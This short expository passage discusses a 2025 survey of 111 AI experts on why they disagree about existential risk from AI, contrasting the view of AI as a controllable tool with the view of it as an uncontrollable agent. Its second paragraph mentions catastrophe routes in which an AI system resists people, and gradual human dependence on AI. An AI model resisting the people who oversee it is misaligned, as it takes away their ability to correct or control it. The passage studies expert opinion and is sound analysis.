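Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts to find out what explains these differences. Those least familiar with the main ideas of AI safety were the least concerned about catastrophe, and only 21% of the experts had heard of instrumental convergence. But people who already worry about AI are more likely to read about it, and others may have looked at the subject briefly and found it unconvincing, so the survey doesn't show that sceptics are unconcerned because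 they have read too little.

Field found two broad camps, one that sees AI as a controllable tool and one that sees it as an uncontrollable agent. The distinction matters most for the routes that end with an AI system resisting people. Someone in the first camp could dismiss those routes and still worry about gradual handover without contradicting themselves, because people can become dependent on a tool that never resists them.
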